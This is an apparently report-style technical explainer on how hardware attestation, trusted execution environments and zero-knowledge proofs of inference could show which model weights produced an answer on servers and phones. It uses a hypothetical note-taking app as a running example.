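Google's equivalent, Private AI Compute, keeps more of the checking inside the company. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (Google, 2025) explains that the servers attest themselves to an internal system, which compares the evidence with internal reference values. Servers that pass get access to a key, and a phone will only communicate with a server that can show it controls this key. Google therefore runs the attester, the reference value provider and the main verifier.

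Google publishes hashes of the application programs on these servers in a public ledger before they handle any requests. Its description of the ledger doesn't mention model weights. In November 2025, Google said it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in a future release.

Google hired the security company NCC Group to review the system. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review, according to NCC Group's *Google Private AI Compute Review* (2025). They studied the architecture, the encryption between phones and servers, the transparency log and other selected components, including the source code of the server that receives requests. They didn't review the underlying AMD-based TEE platform or the phone apps that use the service.

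The full report, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), lists 11 findings, none rated above medium risk. It concludes that the system protects users well from malicious insiders, but that Google "as a whole organization" could still choose to expose users' data. Anderson and colleagues think this is unavoidable for now, because the hardware has to process unencrypted data and Google designs the AI chips.

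At the time of the review, only Google and auditors it had given internal access could verify the components. The reviewers also couldn't immediately tell whether some programs depended on configuration packages that the log didn't track. This could matter for identifying the model, because software often reads its model's name or location from a configuration file. But the reviewers were studying where users' data might go, and didn't try to establish which weights produced an answer.

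| | Modelwrap | Private Cloud Compute | Private AI Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the server's evidence? | The customer's software | The user's Apple device | Mainly Google's internal system |
| What can outsiders inspect? | The tool's source code and, for public models, the weights | Software releases, some source code and a public log | Hashes of application programs; auditors admitted by Google can see more |
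| Do the public hashes cover weights? | Yes | Apple promises this only for code | Google promises this only for application programs |

Researchers have published attacks that break some TEE guarantees, and flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* reports that an audit of WhatsApp's similar system found eight serious faults involving incomplete measurements. Apple responds by not relying on TEEs alone. On Google's machines, it keeps a permanent record of the hardware and requires evidence from at least two independent manufacturers for components that could expose users' data. On its own servers, it encrypts each request for only a small group of machines, so one compromised machine could read only a few requests. Google sends requests through relays run by other companies, making it harder to single out one person's data. The relays and small groups limit the damage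 to privacy, but they wouldn't help someone detect a false statement about which model was running.

### What can a user check when a request leaves the phone?

On a Pixel phone, users can see in the network log in Settings when the phone has used Private AI Compute. Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple's software chose between the local model and Apple's servers without telling the user, and had no setting to allow only local models. On macOS 15.4, for example, the Mac proofread text locally but used the servers to summarize it. Users of Apple devices can look for evidence afterwards in the Apple Intelligence Report.

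These records help show where an answer came from, but they are less useful for identifying which weights produced it. A user who finds an entry for Private Cloud Compute also benefits from the automatic check of the server's software, without having to understand or repeat it.

If Larkpad sent notes to another company's ordinary cloud model, Apple's attestation would cover neither the server nor its model. A developer asked Apple about this in June 2026, in *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, including what users could verify about where a request was processed and whether another company's cloud model would have the same privacy guarantees. The other company would have to offer its own attestation, and the app would have to check it.

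### What do phones attest?

Phones and laptops also check their software as they start, and some of these checks cover AI files. The Eclectic Light Company's *Cryptexes, AI and Creedence Clearwater Revival* (2025) traced a Mac's start-up through its system log. The Mac validated 23 signed disk images, mainly for Apple Intelligence features, before making each one available to the system. This local check is a useful defence against tampering, but it doesn't give the owner or a remote verifier signed evidence of which weights the Mac loaded.

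The attestation services available to apps instead help a company's server decide whether to trust the app contacting it.

Apple's service is called App Attest. Anthropic's *App Attest for iOS and macOS apps* shows how it works when an app uses Claude directly from a phone.

1. The app asks Anthropic's server for a challenge.
2. It uses Apple's service to obtain an attestation that ties a key in the phone's secure hardware to the app's identity and the challenge.
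3. Anthropic's server checks the attestation and gives the app an access token, which expires after an hour.

Anthropic uses the attestation to verify that the request comes from a genuine, unmodified copy of an app that its developer has registered. The attestation identifies the app but not the person using it. Anthropic can then bill the developer without needing a password stored in the app, where someone might extract it.

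Google's Play Integrity has a similar role on Android, but Google acts as the verifier. Following the passport model, Google assesses the app and the phone and returns a signed verdict, which the app passes to the developer's server. The verdict covers whether Google recognizes the app and whether the phone meets a chosen level of integrity.

Android's key attestation works at a lower level, in the phone's secure hardware. The hardware signs a certificate for a new key, using a key that the manufacturer installed, and the certificate can include a server's challenge. Private AI Compute uses this method to check phones before it serves them. Anderson and colleagues write that Google's server checks the device's state and the app's integrity.

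### Why these services don't identify Larkpad's model

If Larkpad used App Attest, its developer's server could verify that requests came from a real copy of Larkpad. This would help the developer keep impostors off a paid server. It would hardly help a user check the developer's claim about the model, because the developer both makes the claim and receives the evidence.

The model would also be outside the measurement, because Larkpad downloads the 2 GB model file after installation and an attestation of the app doesn't include the file's hash. Having Apple host the download might not change this. In *Security architecture and asset protection for Apple-hosted Background Assets*, a developer considering Apple's hosting service asked how Apple authenticates downloads, having found only a requirement for HTTPS in the public documentation. HTTPS protects a file on its way to the phone, but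 it doesn't prove to anyone else which file arrived.

Evidence that Larkpad was genuine would cover the weights indirectly, as a log entry for the app would, if the app's code contained the model's hash and refused to run a model that didn't match it. Anyone who read the code to confirm this would also need to know which version the phone was running. Play Integrity reports an app's version number, but Anthropic's server identifies an iPhone app by its developer's team ID and its bundle ID, which normally stay the same when the app is updated.

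The evidence can go to someone other than the app's developer. In Anthropic's case, it goes to the company that supplies the model. A regulator or an independent auditor could also receive it on its own server, if the developer built the app to contact that server. The auditor could examine one version of Larkpad and then receive evidence that phones in ordinary use had genuine copies of it. This would be a new use for services designed to prevent fraud. Researchers have also built systems in which a device's secure hardware attests the weights themselves.

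When attestation involves a model on a customer's device, it often benefits the model's owner. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that wants to keep its model secret from attackers, possibly including the customer. The device has to pass attestation before the manufacturer sends it the model or the decryption key. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* presents a draft format for a similar arrangement on companies' servers. A signed document names the weights and the software approved to run them, and a separate service releases the key only to that software. The foundation warns that approval doesn't make the software safe. An approved program that has a function for exporting the weights will still have it after passing attestation.

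### Who decides which devices pass?

Hardware attestation has become controversial because services can use it to reject phones as well as to trust them. Tsai (2026) collects several sides of the argument in *Attestation News*.

Supporters of remote attestation want to prevent fraud and abuse. The European Union's age-verification project, for example, lets people prove that they are over a certain age without giving their name or date of birth. This proof would be much less useful if someone could copy it to other phones, so the project keeps the necessary keys in protected hardware. One of its maintainers has confirmed that hardware-bound attestation is mandatory. Simon Støvring, the app developer who makes Canvases, welcomed App Attest coming to Macs in macOS 27 because it would help him protect the servers behind his app's AI and sharing features.

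Opponents argue that remote attestation gives Apple and Google too much control over which devices people can use. The GrapheneOS project, which develops an independent operating system based on Android, says these services are meant to keep people from using hardware and software that the two companies haven't approved, and that banks and government services are the main adopters. It says Play Integrity already requires hardware attestation for its strongest level and is gradually requiring it for a more commonly used one, which will increasingly lock out competitors. Critics of the age-verification project have similar concerns about Linux, modified versions of Android and apps that people compile themselves. One of them also objects to making a European public service depend on American companies.

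Secure hardware can keep a key from being copied under an independent operating system too, so the need to protect a key doesn't by itself justify limiting people to two companies' systems. In the RATS design, the verifier's policy determines which software is acceptable, so a bank that ran its own verifier could add GrapheneOS to its reference values. The bank would have to assess the system and keep the values up to date. Accepting Google's verdict is less work, but it leaves much of the decision to Google.

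Regulators would face the same choice if they required apps to prove which model they run. A rule that accepted only evidence from Apple's and Google's services could exclude people who use independent systems, even though some of them would be unusually able to inspect the model file themselves.

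## Can a phone's secure hardware prove which weights are running?

Phones on sale today don't appear to prove which weights they are running, although researchers have built prototypes that partly do so. The main obstacle is memory. On most Android phones, the trusted execution environment (TEE) is Arm TrustZone, which divides the processor into a "normal world" for the operating system and apps and a "secure world" for a few trusted programs. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2025) puts the secure world's memory at 10 to 32 MB. Larkpad's 2 GB model is at least 60 times that size.

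App developers usually can't put their own programs in a phone's secure world. *AnBridge*, by Farina, Della Corte and colleagues, explains that phone makers are reluctant to admit other companies' programs because a fault in one could endanger everything else on the phone. The few they accept have to pass the maker's own tests, which delays development.

Researchers have published three ways around the memory limit:

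- The phone can run the model inside the TEE in pieces.
- It can run the model in ordinary memory while a program in the TEE checks it from time to time.
- It can use a hypervisor, a small program beneath the operating system that divides up the phone's memory, to create an isolated virtual machine with room for more.

Running the model in pieces is the simplest method, but it is very slow. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which passes its output to the next. The phone copies as many layers as will fit into secure memory, runs them, and replaces them with the next few. It has to go through the whole stack again for every token. When Zhang and colleagues tried this, each token took 5.7 times as long as normal with 4-bit weights and 7.3 times as long with 8-bit weights. At that rate, a summary that normally takes a 4-bit model 5 seconds would take almost half a minute.

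### A fingerprint hidden in the weights

*DeepAttest* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) described the first system that checks a neural network from inside a device's TEE while the network runs outside it. The same problem arose on a smaller scale, because Intel SGX, the TEE that Laminator also uses, had 128 MB of secure memory and a common image-recognition network took up 189 MB.

In DeepAttest, the device's maker adjusts the network so that some of its weights carry a hidden fingerprint, a string of bits specific to that device. The maker also puts the secret keys in the TEE so that it can read the fingerprint. During a check, the TEE copies the marked weights into secure memory, extracts the fingerprint and compares it with the correct one. If any bit is wrong, the device stops the network.

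Chen and colleagues designed DeepAttest for a commercial purpose, to let makers of AI hardware control which networks their customers ran on it. A customer would buy a marked network from the maker, and the device would refuse any other. The possible attackers they list include "untrusted users" who load their own network. DeepAttest therefore checks the model for the device's maker, and partly to guard against the device's owner.

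Zhang and colleagues point out that DeepAttest handles only networks with millions of weights and doesn't support the TEEs in Arm processors. Farinaz Koushanfar worked on both DeepAttest and Zhang's project.

### How AttestLLM checks a model while it writes

AttestLLM extends this idea to models with billions of weights. It hides a watermark in each layer's activations, so the TEE can check any layer without running the rest of the model. The device's vendor prepares the model once, as follows.

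1. The vendor runs sample text through the model and records each layer's largest activation. Layers with large activations tend to matter more to the quality of the answers, so they carry fewer bits of the watermark. The share for each layer is proportional to 1 ÷ its largest activation. If a model had two layers with peaks of 1 and 3, and 40 bits to divide, the first layer would carry 30 and the second 10.
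2. The vendor adjusts the weights slightly, together with a secret decoding matrix for each layer. The aim is that, for a secret set of "trigger" texts, the matrix turns the layer's output into the right bits. The adjustment minimizes |decoded bits − intended bits| + α × (change in the weights)², where the second term keeps the new weights close to the old ones.
3. The vendor quantizes the model and adjusts it again, because quantization damages the watermark. In a test on a small Llama model without this second adjustment, only 87.5% of the layers passed.
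4. The vendor encrypts the decoding matrices and the saved trigger inputs for each layer, and stores them on the device.

By default, the phone then checks the model once for every 100 tokens it writes.

1. A timer inside the TEE starts the check, and the TEE picks between two and six layers at random, depending on the model.
2. The phone copies those layers into protected memory.
3. The TEE runs each layer on its saved input, decodes the output and compares the bits.
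4. If every bit matches, the model carries on writing. Otherwise the TEE raises an alert and resets the device.

The hypervisor monitors the memory that holds the running model. This is meant to prevent anyone from presenting an approved model for the checks while a different one generates the answers. If the TEE gets no response in time, the hypervisor stops the app.

TrustZone's usual memory is too small even for these checks, so AttestLLM also relies on a virtual machine. The virtual machine had 512 MB of memory in the experiments, which ran on a test board with an eight-core Arm processor, 16 GB of memory and Android 13. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 3 with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion, and Phi-4 with 15 billion. They quantized each model to both 4 and 8 bits.

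The TEE recovered 100% of the watermark bits from every marked model. It recovered 56% to 81% of the bits from unmarked copies, and none of their layers passed the check. The watermark lowered average accuracy by less than 0.2%. The checks also used far fewer resources than running the whole model inside the TEE.

| Added cost per token, on average | AttestLLM | Model in pieces inside the TEE |
|---|---|---|
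| Time, 4-bit models | 9.3% | 472.8% |
| Time, 8-bit models | 8.3% | 626.3% |
| Energy, 4-bit models | 7.3% | 87.8% |
| Energy, 8-bit models | 7.0% | 247.2% |

### How likely is AttestLLM to miss a change?

Because the TEE checks only a few layers at a time, it can miss a change to the others. Zhang and colleagues work through an example with Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers. Suppose someone has altered 4 of them and the TEE checks 4 per round. The chance that all 4 checked layers are unaltered is

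32/36 × 31/35 × 30/34 × 29/33 ≈ 0.61.

A single round is therefore more likely than not to miss the change. But a 1,000-token conversation includes 10 rounds, and the chance that all of them miss it is 0.61^10, or about 0.7%.

The chance of catching a change depends heavily on how much the model writes. A 200-token summary in Larkpad would include only two rounds, which would miss the same change 37% of the time. Each further summary would improve the odds of catching it. Vendors can also choose a different interval between rounds. Zhang and colleagues suggest 50 tokens where privacy is critical and 200 to 500 where speed matters more.

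Replacing the whole model is much easier to detect because every layer is then wrong, so the first round should catch it. The group tested this by training a marked 8-bit Llama 3 8B further on another dataset. Every layer they changed failed the check, both when they changed 4 of the 32 layers and when they changed all of them.

Because of this sensitivity, Larkpad's fine-tuned model would fail the check unless the phone's vendor had marked it, even though the developer had a good reason to fine-tune it. Shipping the fine-tune as an adapter wouldn't help, because AttestLLM treats an adapter added to the running model as tampering.

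### What the watermark shows, and to whom

These results depend on several assumptions:

- Nobody can interfere with the TEE.
- The operating system is trustworthy and reports changes to the memory that holds the weights.
- The trigger texts, decoding matrices and watermark bits stay secret.
- Finding and replacing every layer would take an attacker too long, because the device stores the weights in shuffled order.
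- Other defences deal with side channels.

Trusting the operating system stands out because one of the main reasons to use a TEE is to protect against a compromised operating system. DeepAttest also considers the case where the operating system may be corrupt, and uses a secure timer to start the checks.

A more basic limitation for users is that the device's vendor is the verifier. The vendor chooses the watermark, holds the secrets and decides which models may run. Zhang and colleagues are worried that someone such as a reseller might replace the model that came with a device, and AttestLLM would protect buyers from that too. But users don't receive a signed statement about the model. If the phone still worked, they could infer only that it had detected no problem.

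The watermark also shows that the vendor approved the model, but not which model it is. A vendor could put the same watermark in a 4-billion-parameter model and a 3-billion-parameter one, and both would pass. A hash of each copied layer would identify the weights more directly, and publishing it wouldn't weaken the check. Zhang and colleagues compared their method's overhead only with that of running the model inside the TEE, so it isn't clear how much slower or faster hashing would be.

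### From attestation to proof of execution

Remote attestation can show what software is on a machine, but not what the machine then computes. A "proof of execution" also shows that a particular program ran to completion and produced a particular result. This addresses the third of the four checks, whether the file produced this answer.

In *VECODI*, Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026) built such a system for microcontrollers, the small, cheap chips in sensors and other simple devices.

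1. The model's provider installs the program and the model on the device. The secure world keeps a hash that covers both.
2. Before the first run, the secure world checks the program and the model against this hash and locks the memory that holds them.
3. Someone with permission asks for a result. The signed request contains a counter that goes up each time, so nobody can reuse an old request.
4. The secure world turns off interrupts, the signals that let other software take over the processor. The program reads its sensor and runs the model without interruption.
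5. If the run finishes, the secure world signs a statement that covers the program, the model, the counter, the settings and the result. An incomplete run produces no statement.
6. The verifier checks the signature and compares the program and the model with the ones it expected.

The sensor reading isn't part of the statement. A verifier can therefore check how the device classified a photograph without seeing the photograph.

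Kiri and colleagues run the model's program in an intermediate environment called Shangri-La, because a bug in the program could expose other secrets if it ran in the secure world. Shangri-La is protected from ordinary software and can't interfere with the secure world. The design reduces the code in the secure world from 34,865 lines to 1,523, and that code stays the same whatever model the device runs.

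The test board had 192 KB of ordinary memory and 64 KB of secure memory. The model, an image classifier, took up 76 KB. One run took about 1.16 seconds. The isolation added 0.83 milliseconds to this, and signing the statement took another 230 milliseconds. The board rejected a reused request, a request beyond the permitted number and an attempt to pass off a different model.

If a phone could do the same, each Larkpad summary could come with a signed statement identifying the model that wrote it. A regulator could then check in June which model wrote a summary in March, if somebody had saved the statement. PAL\*M already produces similar statements, but only on servers.

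VECODI is far from being able to do this on a phone. Larkpad's model is about 26,000 times larger than the one on the test board. Turning off interrupts for a second is acceptable on a simple sensor, but a phone that did this while writing a summary couldn't respond to a touch or a call. Kiri and colleagues suggest adding an existing method that allows interrupts, but haven't done so. Their design also assumes a single-core chip, but phones have several cores.

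They also trust the model's provider, reasoning that it can choose the model anyway. This makes sense if the danger is malware on a medical sensor. In Larkpad's case, the provider is the developer, whose claim is being checked. A proof that Larkpad's program had run wouldn't mean much until a regulator had examined the program. If the developer had encrypted some of the weights, the regulator could tell whether they had changed since last month, but couldn't compare them with a published model.

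### Keeping the model secret from its user

VECODI is also meant to keep the model secret. It limits how many results a customer can request, because someone with enough of them could train a copy. Secrecy is the main aim of much of the research on running models with a TEE. Kiri and colleagues compare VECODI with four other systems for TrustZone devices, including ASGARD, a 2025 system that protects a device's models with an isolated virtual machine. They judge that all five protect the model from direct theft, but only VECODI lets a verifier check its results.

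*Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) explicitly treats the device's user as the adversary. The system lets a phone or laptop run a company's model without revealing the weights to the device's owner.

1. The device's TEE proves to the company's server that it is genuine.
2. The device downloads the encrypted model, and the server sends the decryption key directly to the TEE.
3. The TEE decrypts the weights and disguises them. For a layer with a weight matrix X, it computes P × X × Q, where P and Q are secret random matrices.
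4. The TEE puts the disguised weights in ordinary memory, where the GPU can use them.
5. For each request, the TEE disguises the input, the GPU runs the disguised model and the TEE converts the output into the real answer.

Amulet uses the TEE only for the input and output of each request, so it is much faster than systems that keep moving layers in and out. Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as an unprotected model, and was 8 to 9 times faster than running everything inside the TEE. Mao and colleagues tested models up to GPT-2, which is small by today's standards.

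Amulet would make it harder for an outsider to identify a model. A user who looked in the phone's memory would find only disguised weights, whose hash wouldn't match any published file. Amulet uses remote attestation, but the evidence goes to the company that supplied the model, which already knows what it is.

Private weights can still be checked. Tinfoil's Modelwrap, for example, lets customers confirm that the weights haven't changed without revealing them. But designers have to include this deliberately, and they have had more reason to work on preventing theft. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on the security of on-device models. About half of the defences dealt with intellectual property, compared with about a quarter of the attacks. Companies that have paid to train a model have an obvious reason to fund that work, while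 users who want to know which model they have are not organized to demand a way to check.

### Protected virtual machines on Android

The third way around TrustZone's memory limit is pKVM, a hypervisor already in Android that can create protected virtual machines beside the main Android system. According to the Android Open Source Project, pKVM keeps a protected machine's code intact and its data private even if someone has compromised the main system. Each machine usually runs Microdroid, a very small version of Android.

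pKVM has passed a demanding security evaluation. Google says that it is the first software security system for mass-market electronics to reach SESIP Level 5, a grade in a certification scheme for connected devices. The certificate covers the hypervisor and doesn't concern any model that runs on top of it.

According to the Linux Plumbers Conference slides *Android Virtualization Framework* (2022), a protected machine's secret key is calculated from a secret unique to the phone and measurements of all the machine's software, from the bootloader to the app. Changing the software changes the key, so the modified machine can't decrypt what the original one stored.

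Farina and colleagues showed that Android apps can move their models into these machines without being completely rewritten. They built two apps and ran them on a Pixel 7 Pro. One recognizes food in photographs with a 146 KB model, and the other uses a 26 MB model to check whether a comment breaks a social network's rules. Protection increased the typical processing time from 2.5 to 2.6 milliseconds for a photograph and from 407 to 410 milliseconds for a comment. Loading the larger model for the first time took 765 milliseconds with protection and 207 without it.

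In both apps, the developer's server checks the attestation before it releases the key that decrypts the model. A developer might want this check because someone using the comment app, for example, could try to modify the model on their phone to post a banned comment.

A language model would be harder to move into a protected machine because the phone would have to set aside gigabytes of memory for the machine, and the model would run slowly without a GPU or another accelerator. Farina and colleagues say that giving a protected machine secure and efficient access to a GPU is still a challenge.

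### What Android's certificate covers

A protected machine can prove what it is running to anyone who sends it a challenge, not just to the app's developer. The Android Open Source Project's *VM Remote Attestation* mentions machine learning as one reason for this feature. A small intermediate virtual machine first proves to a server, such as Google's, that it is on a genuine phone. It then checks the protected machine and issues a certificate, which contains the challenge, a statement of whether the machine is secure, and a list of the app packages and system modules that the machine has loaded. Each item on the list has four fields:

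- its name
- its security version
- a hash of its code
- a hash that identifies the authority behind it.

There is no separate field for weights. A package's hash would probably cover a model packed inside it, but not one that the app downloads later, as Larkpad does.

Developers could close this gap without changing Android. The protected machine receives a private key that nobody else has, along with the certificate. A program inside the machine could hash the weights as it loaded them and use the key to sign that hash together with each answer. An auditor who had examined the program could then check which file the phone had loaded and whether that file had produced the answer. No published phone app appears to do this yet.

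Not every Android phone could take part. Google has strongly recommended the attestation feature since Android 15, but phone makers can leave it out or turn it off. The auditor would also have to trust Google, or whoever else ran the server, to recognize genuine phones.

Newer hardware may eventually make this easier. The open-source project Islet has run a small language model, BERT, inside a "realm", an isolated environment defined by Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture. The demonstration includes remote attestation, but it has so far run only on virtual Android devices, and it is designed to keep the model secret.

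### Google's on-device AI seal

Google's account of Gemini's security on Android lists pKVM among the technologies that protect the personal data behind features such as Magic Cue. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) introduced a broader system, Android on-device AI seal (AISeal), on 7 October 2026. Help Net Security's *Android pushes new scam, theft, and AI protections in 2026 update wave* had already named AISeal among the features of Android 17.

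AISeal is a protected virtual machine that several AI services can share, which saves memory and battery. Google designed it to hold databases of personal information, drawn for example from emails, messages and calendars, and to run AI agents that use this information. It is also meant to run foundation models, the large general-purpose models such as Gemini Nano, but only through what Ang and Jiang call "future integrations with AICore", so the October announcement doesn't mean that Gemini Nano has moved into the protected machine.

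The main benefit is privacy. An assistant that summarizes someone's schedule can read the calendar and run the model inside the protected machine, and only the summary should come out. The calendar is supposed to stay private even if an attacker has taken over the rest of Android.

Google doesn't appear to have announced a way for users to get proof of which model ran inside AISeal. The new user controls it has described concern activity and data. AndroidGuys' *Google details security and privacy framework for Gemini Intelligence on Android* reports that Google plans to show which AI assistants were active in the past 24 hours and which apps they used. A test version of Android 17 also lets people record the data that leaves Private Compute Core, the isolated part of Android behind features such as Live Caption. Users can choose a limited log of up to three days or a detailed one of up to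 12 hours, according to *New Android 17 QPR2 feature lets you peek inside your phone's secure sandbox* (Siddiqui and AssembleDebug, 2026).

Once AICore works with AISeal, Google could have the protected machine sign a hash of the model's weights. An outsider could then compare hashes to tell whether two phones had the same model, or whether one phone's model had changed, even without a published hash.

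## Can a mathematical proof take the place of trusted hardware?

On servers, a mathematical proof can already show which weights produced an answer, but generating the proof takes roughly 40 to 100 times as much computation as running the model. Nobody appears to have produced such a proof for a language model on a phone. Proofs are attractive because anyone can check them with ordinary software, whereas hardware evidence always depends on the company that made the chip.

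A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a proof of inference, the statement is that a particular answer came from running particular weights on a particular question. The company that runs the model can keep the weights secret. The verifier needs only the question, the answer, the proof and a short value that stands for the weights.

### From weights to proof

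*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the parts that most of these systems share. To prove which model wrote a summary, Larkpad's developer would follow roughly these steps.

1. The developer computes a short value from the weights, called a commitment, and publishes it. In many systems it is the root of a Merkle tree over an encoded copy of the weights. The developer can later "open" the commitment, which means revealing a value and proving that it agrees with the committed weights.
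2. The developer runs the model on the note and keeps all the intermediate numbers.
3. Software turns the run into equations. If the model multiplies the inputs 5 and 4 by the weights 3 and −2 and adds the results, the equation is 3 × 5 − 2 × 4 = 7. The real arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime.
4. The developer's computer, the prover, answers random questions that each test a huge number of equations at once. It also commits to the intermediate numbers, so it can't change them to suit the questions.
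5. The verifier checks these answers against the commitment, the note and the summary.

The two sides don't have to be online at the same time, because the prover can calculate each question from a hash of everything it has sent so far. Using the hash stops the prover from choosing convenient questions. Larkpad's developer could therefore save a proof in March, and a regulator could check it in June without having the weights.

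### Checking a large sum with a few questions

Most of a language model's computation is adding up products. Many provers handle this with the sumcheck protocol, which lets a verifier check a sum without adding it up. Suppose the prover has committed to the four numbers below and claims that they total 11.

| | Column 0 | Column 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Row 1 | 5 | 1 |

1. The prover sends a formula for the total of row r, which is 5 + r. The verifier works out that rows 0 and 1 total 5 and 6, which add up to 11.
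2. The verifier picks a random row, say row 4. The grid has no row 4, but if each column continued in a straight line, row 4 would contain 14 and −5. By the prover's formula, it should total 9.
3. The prover sends a formula for the number in column c of row 4, which is 14 − 19c. The verifier checks that columns 0 and 1 add up to 9.
4. The verifier picks a random column, say column 2, where the formula gives −24.
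5. The prover opens the commitment at row 4, column 2, and the verifier checks that the value is −24.

If the numbers didn't total 11, the prover would have to send a false formula in step 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula would almost certainly give the wrong total for a random row. The prover would then need another false formula, and the opening would expose it at the end. In a real proof the verifier chooses from a huge range of numbers, so a false total is extremely unlikely to pass by chance. Sums of products need curves instead of straight lines, but the reasoning is the same. Each round halves the problem, so a sum of a million terms takes about 20 rounds.

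### Why are rounding and attention so expensive?

A processor rounds numbers with very little computation, but the equations in a proof contain only addition and multiplication. To prove that 1,000 ÷ 64 rounds to 16, the prover can supply a remainder of 8 and show that 1,000 + 32 = 16 × 64 + 8. Adding 32, half of 64, makes the division round to the nearest whole number. The prover must also show that the remainder is between 0 and 63, because otherwise it could claim any result and adjust the remainder to fit. It does this with a lookup argument, which proves that a value appears in a fixed table.

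Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, counted about 108 billion lookups in a proof covering 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model.

Rounding is also a problem because models normally use floating-point arithmetic, which can round differently on different chips. A rounding difference can change one word, which can then change everything after it. Sable avoids this by replacing the model with an integer version in which every rounding step is fixed. The integer version is a slightly different model. On a standard test text, its first choice for the next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions, and it scored 81.8% on the MMLU exam, compared with 83.2% for the original.

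Attention is the step in which a model weighs each token against the ones before it. Softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. Softmax uses exponentials, which are awkward to write as additions and multiplications, so the prover looks them up in a table as well.

The number of scores grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 4,096 tokens has about 8.4 million pairs to score, and Solberg's model scores them 40 times in each of its 64 layers, for a total of more than 21 billion scores. Proving one text of 16,384 tokens took 398 seconds, compared with 253 seconds for four texts of 4,096 tokens. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving how well a finished model performs on an auditor's texts, softmax took 56% to 64% of the proving time for models with a little over a billion parameters.

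Computing attention more precisely would recover about a third of the accuracy that Sable's integer version loses, measured by how well the model predicts text. Solberg estimates that the extra precision would add 30% to the proving time at 4,096 tokens and 68% at 16,384.

### What do proofs cost in 2026?

The computation needed to prove inference has fallen very quickly. *DiFR* (November 2025) called proofs impractical for production, citing a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. A year later, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which can prove inference for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters that uses about 16 billion of them for each token.

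The table compares it with zkLLM, an important earlier system, and three others from 2026. The company Attestable announced one of these, and *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes another. All five ran on a single GPU.

| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13B | 803 s for 2,048 tokens (0.39 s per token) | under 200 kB | A100 |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31B | 0.019 s per token | 4.4–7.9 MiB | H100 |
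| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B | 223 s for 24 texts of 1,024 tokens (0.009 s per token) | 18.8 MB per text | H100 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens (0.023 s per token) | 134.8 MiB | RTX PRO 6000 |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6B | 450 s for one response | 8 MiB | RTX 6000D |

Checking a proof takes much less time than producing one. On an ordinary processor, checking takes 18.8 seconds for Sable's proof and 10.8 seconds for Song's. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured a checking time of 2.36 seconds for zkLLM with a 7-billion-parameter model.

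The proving times are harder to compare because the systems prove different things. By default, each FlashProve proof checks only the token that follows a 1,024-token text, so each checked token takes about 9 seconds of GPU time. An optional setting checks every token of a reply but applies a looser test. Solberg points out that FlashProve would also accept a reply that the provider had cut short.

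Sable covers the whole reply, including where it should stop, but it is not zero-knowledge. About 19,000 of its proofs would together reveal enough to reconstruct all the model's weights, so Solberg recommends it only for open models.

Attestable's figures are hard to assess because the company didn't name its proof system or publish an analysis of how difficult it would be to cheat, as noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes.

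Song objects to integer versions of models because companies don't run them. FlashProve-Next leaves the ordinary floating-point model in place, records its intermediate results and proves that a random sample of the computation falls within normal rounding error. Its guarantee is weaker, because at the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every response and still pass. Song argues that common forms of cheating would still fail, since switching to a cheaper model makes the whole computation wrong. Lowering the share that could be skipped from a half to a tenth would increase the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the work of proving about 6.6 times.

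### Could a phone produce the proof?

Memory is the first obstacle. Sable used 37 GiB of GPU memory and 101 GiB of ordinary memory. Song's prover reached about 100 GiB with a model less than a sixth the size of Larkpad's. By comparison, the test board that stood in for a phone in AttestLLM had 16 GB in total.

Time would be a problem even if the proof fitted. In Sable, proving a run of the main model takes 41 to 50 times as long as the run itself. If a phone could match the 50-fold figure, a summary that took 5 seconds to write would take more than 4 minutes to prove, probably with the processor working hard throughout. About 14 proofs the size of Sable's smallest for that model would take up as much storage as Larkpad's 2 GB model.

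Proofs are closer to practical for smaller models. Xia and colleagues list DeepProve, which runs without a GPU and can prove up to 86 tokens per minute for Gemma 3 270M. At that rate, proving a 200-token summary would take over two minutes on a server processor, and Larkpad's model is about 15 times larger. *Bionetta* (2025), a report from Rarimo and Distributed Lab, describes proofs that phones can produce, but for neural networks designed to be easy to prove.

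Larkpad could have a server generate the proof, but the server would need the note and all the intermediate numbers. The proof would show which model processed the note, but a user who chose the app to keep notes on the phone would lose that protection.

A lighter method might suit phones better. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes committing to all the model's intermediate values, then opening only a few randomly chosen paths through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking about 12, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a run of Llama 2 7B. The proof was about 3.4 MB. The method offers weaker assurance than a full proof because it leaves most of the computation unchecked, and each opening reveals some of the weights.

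An auditor who has the model file may not need a proof. If Larkpad used an integer version like Sable's, the auditor could run the same note through the saved March model and get the same summary, bit for bit. This would take about as much computation as producing the summary once. Proofs are more useful when the verifier can't have the weights or lacks the computing resources to run them.

### What does the proof leave open?

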